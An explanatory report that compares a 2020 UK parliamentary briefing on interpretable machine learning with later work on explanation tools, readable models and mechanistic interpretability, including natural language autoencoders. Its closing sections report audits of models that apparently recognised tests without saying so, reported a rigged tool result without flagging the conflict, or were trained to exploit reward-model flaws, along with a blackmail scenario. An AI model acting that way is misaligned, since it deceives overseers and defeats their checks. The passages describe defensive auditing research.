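# POSTnote 633 (2020) on interpretable machine learning, and how its outlook compares with what followed

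## What did POSTnote 633 say, and what did it expect?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer system works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Some of these systems are so complex that even the people who built them cannot fully explain why they produced a given output. Interpretable machine learning tries to address this by keeping systems simple enough to follow or by building tools that explain the complex ones.

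In October 2020 the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) published *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), Lorna Christie's four-page introduction to the field for MPs and peers. It is number 633 in POST's series of short briefings, called POSTnotes. POST serves both Houses of Parliament, mainly their select committees, which examine government policy. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, authors often interview people in universities, industry, government and charities, and outside experts may review a draft. The author and the head of POST decide what goes in. They try to show a range of opinion without adopting any of it, and they do not normally update a briefing after publication.

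Christie consulted widely. POST thanked 44 people by name and marked 34 of them as external reviewers, along with members of its own board. They came from technology companies (DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM), universities, government bodies and campaigning foundations, and two worked at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Several had written the research she summarised. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, for example, was lead author of a paper arguing that EU data protection law contained no right to an explanation, and of another proposing one of the explanation tools in the note. So the note is probably a fair sample of what informed people, mostly in Britain, thought in 2020.

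Two inquiries had already brought the subject to Parliament's attention. One, by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence under Lord Clement-Jones, led to the report *AI in the UK* in April 2018. The committee called for AI systems that developers, users and regulators could all understand, and opposed deploying any system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. It wanted this "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy", according to *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a summary of the inquiry by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Some witnesses had warned that such a rule would hold AI back in critical fields, while others worried that people could not contest a decision that nobody could explain. Christie passed on the recommendation but did not mention that the Lords would accept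 a possible loss of power and accuracy, although she discusses that trade-off throughout the rest of her briefing.

The other inquiry was *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020), by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which monitors the ethical conduct of public officials. The committee told the government that explanations matter for public accountability and that official guidance on AI needed to be easier to use. (Christie dated the review to January 2020, but it came out in February.) On the day of publication, the committee's chair, Evans (2020), wrote in *Civil Service World* that the rules for AI in the public sector were "still a work in progress".

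### The problem as Christie described it

The systems that worried people most in 2020 used deep learning. A deep-learning system consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers, with each layer taking the previous one's outputs as its inputs. Developers give it large amounts of example data, known as training data, from which it builds a model that it can apply to new cases. POST gave three main examples of organisations using machine learning in decisions: sifting job applicants, predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and analysing medical data to help doctors diagnose patients. Sometimes a person weighed the system's output alongside other information, and sometimes the output took effect without human involvement.

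Christie used the term "black box" both for systems too complex for anyone to follow and for systems whose owners keep the workings secret. In either case, outsiders struggle to check whether the system is safe and fair. She supported the concern about fairness with a 2019 study of an algorithm in US hospitals, which found that it was less likely to refer Black people to healthcare programmes than White people who were equally sick. Experts had also warned that opacity might slow the adoption of machine learning.

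The note defined "interpretability" as the ability to present or explain a system's decision-making in terms that people can understand. Christie remarked that usage was inconsistent and treated "explainability" as much the same thing. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), one of her main sources, distinguished an interpretable system, where there is some sense of how the technology works, from an explainable one, where a wider range of users can understand why it reached a conclusion. It also called a system "transparent" if people can inspect its data or algorithm, and "contestable" if they have enough information to argue against its decisions. These distinctions matter in practice because an engineer may understand a lending system well enough to trace a fault in it, while an applicant still can't tell why they were refused a loan.

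Christie raised the same point by asking who needs an explanation, and when. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, had put several scenarios to a citizens' jury of 36 people. The jurors thought explanations were more important in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare, where they cared more about accuracy. This was one small group, but its view is hard to reconcile with the Lords' position that any high-impact system must provide explanations, however much accuracy is lost.

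There were two technical routes to interpretability. A developer could use an inherently interpretable model, one kept simple enough for a person to follow directly. Or the developer could keep the black box and apply a separate tool to it afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. The note covered three such tools:

- proxy models, which are simpler imitations of the complex system;
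- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output;
- counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected loan applicant, for instance, what would have had to be different for the answer to be yes.

Companies also had reasons not to explain their algorithms. They might regard them as valuable intellectual property or not want to pay for producing explanations. A bank that published the signs its fraud detector uses would also be showing fraudsters what to avoid.

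### Six expectations

The note contains no dated or numerical forecast, such as when researchers would be able to explain deep learning, how many organisations would use the tools, or when Parliament would legislate. This is partly because POST's practice is to report what "some stakeholders" and "others" think. But the note's statements about what is possible, what is at an early stage and what experts dispute imply six expectations.

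1. Some deep-learning decisions may resist full explanation. In some cases, Christie wrote, it "may not be possible to explain completely" how a system produced its outputs. The hedging is heavy ("some cases", "may", "completely"), so this is an easy expectation to meet. Only a general method for explaining such systems in full would overturn it.

2. Explanation tools were immature, and their accuracy was limited. Because some were at an early stage of development, "their use is not currently widespread". Proxy models could give useful insights but "may be limited in how fully they represent its behaviour", that is, the behaviour of the system they imitate. Microsoft and IBM had already released software toolkits for developers.

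3. Experts would go on disputing whether simpler models could replace black boxes without a loss of accuracy. Some told Christie that a restriction to interpretable methods would limit what the technology could do, and she gave the spotting of anomalies in video footage as a case where a substitute might perform worse. Others held that "there is not always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability", a view for which she cited the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had advised organisations to prefer interpretable methods where possible, above all where the stakes were high.

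4. Explanations can raise trust, and they can also mislead. Some research had found that explaining an outcome increased public confidence, though the effect varied with the application and the type of explanation. An oversimplified account might instead give users "a false sense of understanding" and lead them to rely on the system too much.

5. The legal right to an explanation was weak. How far the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gave people such a right was "an area of debate". The relevant provisions also covered only fully automated decisions, and experts pointed out that "few significant decisions are fully automated". Some wanted the law to reach decisions in which a machine played only a part.

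6. Accountability would need more than explanations, and most of the machinery for it was still at the proposal stage. Researchers and campaigners wanted developers to keep detailed records, publish fact sheets on their systems and assess the likely impact before deployment. They also wanted outside bodies to audit algorithms, but there was "no mandatory requirement for them in the UK". Canada had gone further, and in 2020 made impact assessments compulsory for automated decision systems across its public sector.

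Christie's statements about the use of tools and about audits described the situation in 2020, and both include the word "currently". They are expectations only in the weak sense that she presented both as work still to be done. Her remark about deep learning goes further, because it concerns what anybody could explain at all. Her warning about misleading explanations concerns human psychology as much as software, so better tools would not necessarily remove the problem.

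Ethical guidelines for AI, by contrast, were plentiful. Christie cited a 2019 count of 84 sets worldwide, and complaints that they lacked specific actions and coordination.

### What the note left out

Christie did not discuss large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. OpenAI had described GPT-3, the model that first showed many researchers the range of tasks these models could do, in May 2020, five months before the note came out. The systems in the note mostly sort, score, recognise or predict, and none of them writes long passages of text. This difference affects what counts as an explanation. If a system rejects a job applicant, there is one output to explain, and an explanation can list the facts about the applicant that counted against them. A page of advice written by a system has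 hundreds of words to account for, and no single decision that such a list could explain.

The 134 endnotes also omit "Circuits", a research project that Chris Olah and colleagues introduced in March 2020, which tried to explain image-recognition networks by tracing the computations inside them. Christie cited a paper on machine-learning explanations from that July, so timing does not fully explain the omission. She wrote that researchers were trying to understand how complex systems "function internally", but the three tools she described all relate a system's inputs to its outputs, and Wachter's paper on counterfactual explanations has "Without Opening the Black Box" in its title.

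Both omissions are understandable. Only selected outsiders could use GPT-3 at the time, and the Circuits work had no obvious bearing on hiring, sentencing or diagnosis. A four-page briefing for legislators had to focus on the systems that public bodies and companies were buying. But both topics became central to the subject within a few years, and a legislator who read only the note would have had no warning of either.

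### POST's later briefings

By December 2023 POST was describing a different technology. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and thrust AI "into a global limelight", as POST's adviser Devyani Gajjar later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article for *Science in Parliament*. Her longer explainer for members, *Artificial intelligence* (POSTbrief 57, 2023), introduced foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, with large language models as the main example. In it, Gajjar reported that the model underlying ChatGPT had learned from 300 billion words of internet text. She also warned of "hallucinations", plausible but false statements that arise because the model predicts likely words and cannot check their accuracy. The 2020 note describes no similar problem.

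Much less had changed on opacity. Gajjar explained that a model's output emerges from a path through billions of artificial neurons, and she added liability and possible existential risk to the reasons for concern. But she cited POSTnote 633 for the basic point that some systems may be impossible to understand, and she took its two remedies almost word for word: "designing systems using simpler methods", and using tools to gain some insight into the complex ones. The first remedy is hardly available for a large language model, since nobody has a simple, readable set of rules that can translate, summarise and draft text as well. Gajjar also raised another kind of openness, publishing a model's code so that outside developers can look for faults. That helps with secrecy but does much less about complexity, because a person can have all the code and still not know why the model gave a particular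 answer.

In 2024 POST also published two general pieces on AI, mostly about policy. POSTnote 708, published in January, reported that the UK had no dedicated AI legislation and that some stakeholders wanted mandatory impact assessments and a right to human intervention. These were still only proposals, and were similar to those in Christie's briefing. A short article in May noted that AI ethicists regarded transparency and access to redress as key to the ethical use of AI in decisions, but it did not mention explanation tools.

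Explainability came up again in January 2025, in the briefing *AI and mental healthcare* (Gardiner and Mutebi, 2025). The briefing defined transparency to include the interpretability of a system's outputs, meaning what they mean to the user and why the system behaved as it did. It reported experts' view that patients should know when an AI is involved in their care and should get help to understand the reasons for its decisions. For official guidance on explaining decisions, it still cited the ICO's 2020 document, alongside newer principles from the medicines regulator on machine-learning medical devices.

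Gardiner and Mutebi also had evidence of what could go wrong, because a US eating disorders charity had suspended a chatbot in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight. Some people in the industry told them that rule-based systems, which follow rules people set in advance, might be the better choice for mental healthcare for now. Such systems are more predictable and transparent than ones that learn from data, but less adaptable. Christie's interviewees had debated much the same trade-off in 2020.

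## Did the explanation tools it described prove reliable?

Christie described the tools for explaining black boxes as immature and their results as possibly incomplete. Later tests support her, and some of the problems look permanent. The tools can do fairly well on simple systems, but their explanations may be no better than guesses on the complex systems where people need them most.

### How the tools work

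A hypothetical lender approves a loan only if the applicant's income is at least £30,000 and their debt is at most £10,000. Out of 100 applicants, it approves 60, refuses 30 because they earn too little, and refuses 10 on debt alone. The rule is simple enough to understand without an explanation tool, which makes it easy to check what such tools get right. Outsiders can submit applications and see the decisions, but not the rule.

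An analyst builds a proxy model by feeding the system many inputs, recording the outputs and fitting something simpler to the results. Here the proxy might be "refuse if income is below £30,000". It matches 90 of the 100 decisions but gets all 10 refusals based on debt alone wrong. Anyone in that group who relied on it would think the lender had made a mistake. As Rudin (2018) pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an explanation "that is correct 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time", and users don't know which cases are wrong.

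A proxy can also match a model's decisions while relying on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thought it entirely possible that COMPAS did not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

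LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", builds a proxy for a single decision. It makes altered copies of one person's data, runs them through the black box, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. The weights serve as the explanation. For example, an applicant might have £28,000 of income and £12,000 of debt. If the copies differ from the original by only a few hundred pounds, the lender refuses all of them and both weights are zero. If they differ by several thousand, the lender approves some, so income gets a positive weight and debt a negative one. The user has to choose the range, and the lender's rule doesn't determine which range is right.

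Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to a model's decision. One obvious method is to compare the applicant with an approved one, say with £32,000 of income and £8,000 of debt, and change one feature at a time to match. Raising the income alone does not reverse the refusal, because the debt is still too high, and neither does cutting the debt alone. Both features therefore score 0, which wrongly suggests that neither contributed to the refusal.

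Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every combination of features. The score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the system's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the comparison values. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Then v is 1 when both values come from the approved applicant, and 0 in every other case. With two features, each combination has a weight of one half, so income scores ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −½. Debt also scores −½. The scores add up to −1, the full difference between refusal and approval.

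SHAP, the best-known software for this, normally averages over many comparison cases instead of using one. There is more than one way to average, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that two common definitions of v give the same scores only if the features are independent, which income and debt rarely are.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse the decision, in this case £2,000 more income and £2,000 less debt, and gives no scores. The explanation is correct and the applicant can act on it, but it doesn't show whether someone earning £60,000 could carry more debt.

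Saliency maps apply feature attribution to images. The simplest kind measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's score for a label such as "dog", and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. A popular variant, Guided BackProp, discards negative influences during the calculation. Rudin objected that such a map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same for a single picture of a dog.

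### Tests of the tools

Two years before the note, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and drew new maps at each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change completely as its learned parameters are replaced. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

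Plain gradient maps and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided BackProp and a related method failed because their maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. These maps looked sensible, but they were much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network.

The case against particular methods has since weakened. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided BackProp passed the modified tests. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the randomisation test but drops one of its similarity measures, citing a 2023 finding that such scores can stay deceptively high because some of the image's structure survives the randomisation.

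The warning about judging maps by eye has held up better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, reports that other researchers removed the pixels the maps ranked highest and retrained the networks. Several methods did little better than random rankings, although the choice of replacement pixels can distort such tests. Larger networks have not solved the problem either (*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, 2026).

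Feature attribution tools have a more basic problem, which is that they contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at US technology and financial companies, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where one tool showed a bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting against refusal.

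Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored large patches of the picture, agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. When the researchers asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers showed that they either relied on an arbitrary habit, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know.

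Sarpong and Commey reply that the methods disagree because they compute different things, so it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct. The lender example supports them. The scores of 0 correctly show that fixing one feature would not help, and the scores of −½ correctly divide the blame for the refusal. But this defends the mathematics better than the practice, since an applicant looking at a bar chart cannot tell which of these it shows. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report such choices and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

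A more serious objection came from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered a user who wants to know how a system's output would respond to a small change in one feature, for example whether more income would help or hurt. SHAP and a method called Integrated Gradients both have a property known as completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between this case and the comparison cases. They also have linearity: if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any such method and any reasonably flexible type of model,

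sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

These are the worst-case rates at which the user correctly recognises each of two possible behaviours. Guessing by coin toss also gives rates that total 1.

The proof works because completeness makes the scores depend on how the model behaves far from the applicant. Two models can therefore have identical scores even though extra income helps the applicant under one and hurts them under the other. Scores can mislead even in the simple lender example, where income has a score of −½ but raising it to £32,000 without changing the debt does not change the outcome.

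Because a worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five sets of tabular data (data arranged like a spreadsheet) and three sets of images, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. As an alternative, the researchers proposed changing the input many times and observing the output. Under an assumption about how sharply the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether it responds to any of ten features, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. Rejected applicants usually can't run this check, although it is easy for developers.

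*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and proposed scoring groups of features together. For the lender, a single score of −1 for income and debt combined would be clearer than separate scores of −0.5 for each.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the doubts to counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the system as a whole could be like, meaning that the set of functions that fit both the decision and the explanation is less complex than the set that fits the decision alone. Gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if the system is known only to be a smooth function, and SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The explanations become informative if the developer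 also guarantees that the system is simple or changes slowly, or that the explanation holds for all similar cases.

This is a demanding standard. Our applicant can benefit from being right about two numbers without learning anything about how the lender treats other people. The result is damaging for an auditor, who does need to know that. Christie linked the tools' limited use to their early stage of development, which suggests that they would improve with time, but Günther and colleagues argue that no amount of development will produce a tool of this kind that works for every model.

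On real data, the tools' explanations are often partly faithful to the model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness on a scale where random scores get about 0 and perfect ones get 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, where the chemical measurements are correlated. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on features inside a language model. SHAP was moderately good at ranking the features' importance (0.26 to 0.28) but no better than chance at identifying whether each one pushed the output up or down.

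Even these figures depend on the measure used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes three standard measures that can rank the same two explanations differently.

Specialists still use the tools despite these problems. Bilodeau and colleagues list applications in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis, and 22 of Krishna's 25 interviewees almost always applied several methods to the same prediction. However, Krishna and colleagues picked people who already used such tools, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common the tools are in ordinary organisations. The tools are probably safest as a source of possible explanations, which a developer then checks by changing the input and running the system again. They are reliable for some simple models. For example, LIME recovers the weights of a linear model, but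 anyone with access to the model could read those directly.

### Do simpler models cost accuracy?

Rudin proposed using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin called the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team found errors in the data more easily because they could read the models, and fixing those errors improved the results significantly. In criminal justice, a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, over half of all forms will contain an error.

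*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reported that many practitioners hesitated to give up the accuracy of black-box models and preferred to explain them afterwards. Generalised additive models, a leading type of interpretable model, add up a separate effect for each feature, so a person can inspect the effects one by one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes them as competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but less accurate when the outcome depends on many features in combination.

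The benchmark results are mixed. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines (a modern kind of additive model) were among the best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently ahead at choosing between two categories. The study included no black boxes, but *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) did. On number-prediction datasets from the same collection, the explainable boosting machine ranked above XGBoost, a widely used black box that combines many decision trees.

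Black boxes do better in a broader comparison. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark for tabular data, and by November 2026 *TabAbax* (2026) had ranked 99 methods on the benchmark's 51 datasets. The ratings work like those in chess, and according to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), 1,000 is the rating of a random forest (another combination of decision trees) with default settings.

| Method | Readable? | Rating | Comparisons won |
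|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top-ranked method | No | 1,957 | 95% |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 1,336 | 54% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 41% |
| Random forest, tuned | No | 1,138 | 33% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 17% |

The explainable boosting machine beats the random forest, one of the black boxes Rudin had in mind in 2018, and is not far behind XGBoost. But the best black boxes now score well above XGBoost. In the 2025 ranking, the leader was 160 points above tuned XGBoost, and by November 2026 the gap was 621 points. These figures are not strictly comparable, because ratings depend on which methods take part, but the change is too large to ignore.

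In *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost beat the best readable model on six of seven datasets, but only by 0.004 to 0.064 on an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1. So Rudin was right that a readable model need not be worse, and a lender might reasonably accept a loss of accuracy at the lower end of that range. The stronger claim, that there is usually no significant difference on tabular data, is harder to defend now than it was in 2018.

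The case for simple models is weaker for images and text, since deep networks generally do best where data is plentiful. Rudin conceded their advantage in computer vision but thought that developers could build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in interpretability, whose saliency maps do change when its parameters are randomised. That makes the maps more trustworthy, but they still show only which parts of an image the network uses, and people can't read the classifier as they could read three rules about age and past crimes.

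### What people gain from explanations

Christie expected explanations to raise trust in some cases and mislead people in others. POST's evidence on what the public wants came from the ICO's citizens' jury, whose members cared more about explanations in recruitment than in medical cases such as stroke diagnosis. This seems sensible, as a patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right, while a rejected applicant may want to challenge the decision. But the jurors' preferences don't show that the explanations would help them.

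Krishna and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that give reasons for doubt. In one, data scientists did not understand the explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. In another, models meant to be interpretable made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes, so switching from black boxes to simpler models may not prevent over-reliance.

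More trust is not always an improvement. Christie noted that people sometimes follow a system without applying their own judgement, and sometimes reject its advice even when it performs well. An explanation that raises confidence uniformly would make people less likely to reject good advice but more likely to follow the system uncritically. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) still describes it as unclear whether explanations improve decisions more than the prediction alone does, or mainly affect how confident people feel. To separate these effects, the study revealed information to participants in stages within the same decision. It concluded that the value of AI support depends on the task, and that researchers should measure how well people decide and recover from errors as well as how much they trust the system.

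## How far can researchers now explain what happens inside a model?

Researchers can now identify many of the concepts a large language model represents, and they can sometimes trace how it gets from a prompt to a particular answer. Nobody can fully explain a leading model, so Christie's first expectation, that some deep-learning decisions may not be fully explainable, still held in December 2026. Most of the progress came from mechanistic interpretability, which her note left out.

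LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps all relate a model's inputs to its output. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation in between. In the hypothetical lender's model, a researcher would look for the step that compares income with £30,000 and the step that compares debt with £10,000, then disable one of them and check that the decisions change as predicted. A 2021 paper, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compared this work to turning compiled software back into source code that people can read. Unlike compiled software, though, a model has no original source code written by a programmer. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

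### Circuits, superposition and sparse autoencoders

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that people could understand image-recognition networks one connection at a time. A neuron, one of the network's simple units, adds up signals from the previous layer and passes on the total if it is positive. If researchers know what the earlier neurons detect, they can read the connections as a kind of rule. For example, one neuron detected cars by combining signals from neurons that detected windows, car bodies and wheels. The paper called such a group of connected neurons a circuit.

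Other neurons were "polysemantic", meaning they responded to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each one.

For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if each concept is a direction on a plane, 120 degrees from the others:

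d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The reading for a concept, which measures how strongly it is present, is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a network that discards negative numbers gets the right answer. If the first two are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both appear at half strength. This method therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because all three concepts affect the first neuron.

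A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a second network, which learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few of them. Leaving out constants, its training minimises

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active that feature is. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most strongly.

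By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. But *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best available autoencoder reconstruction usually reduced the model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

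In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to labelled examples. The team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced a broader move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where they could measure whether interpretability helped.

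### Tracing one answer

Features show which concepts are active but not how they lead to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing this. Its researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable imitation made of features and drew a graph of how those features influenced other features and the output.

In one example, the model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It ended the second line with "rabbit". Although the model produces one word at a time, the researchers found features for "rabbit" already active before it began the second line. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the researchers changed something inside the model and observed the effect they had predicted.

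However, the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples came from those successes. Even a successful graph explained only one answer to one prompt, and it relied on an imperfect imitation of the model.

### Turning activations into text

Features and graphs both need trained people to interpret them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to produce explanations in ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, both made from copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text. The second is meant to rebuild the activations from that text alone.

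No one knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers could not grade the text directly. They graded the reconstruction instead, using the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. They trained the second module by ordinary regression to reduce this error, and the first by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that led to a better reconstruction. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

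Text can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on summaries of ordinary documents, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then penalised the text module for drifting too far.

They also checked whether the two modules had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

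Five further tests used cases where the researchers could tell what information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that was clear from the context. Across three Claude models, the explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%, so it had most of its ability before the main training began. A language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so they show that training helps, but not that an NLA can find things other methods can't.

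The better evidence comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, where they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with replies still in the original language. They could check their suspicion against the data and fix the cause.

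In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a circuit-tracing graph supported this.

The audit also looked for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so. This matters because a model might behave better in a test than in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations.

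These percentages don't directly measure what the model had worked out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points from each response and counted the response if an explanation at any of them mentioned a test, so the percentage depends on how many points they sample. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA found fewer signs of suspicion than the model expressed openly. But the percentage rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, so it is probably useful for comparing two tests or two versions of a model.

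NLAs also invent details. In the carrot example, an explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another explanation, of a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the explanations became more informative.

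A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but has no similar way to check a sentence about the model's motives. Christie had warned that oversimplified explanations could give "a false sense of understanding". Fluent English makes this worse, because a wrong paragraph can be as convincing as a right one. Anthropic's researchers use NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

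In the most demanding trial, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to behave badly. The model had learned from made-up documents about a fictional research paper, which described supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training. It exploited those flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The agent succeeded if it found the common cause of the odd behaviours. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even if it had other interpretability tools.

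That is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed more than five times out of six. The NLA also began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it already contained some information about the fictional paper, which may have helped. The NLA still raised the agent's success rate when the agent could search all the training data, but it gave no advantage when the agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training. In that case, the agent often found the documents about the paper almost at once.

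Another limit is the amount of computation an NLA needs. It generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it explains, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run one on every word of a long conversation.

### The dispute over readable neurons

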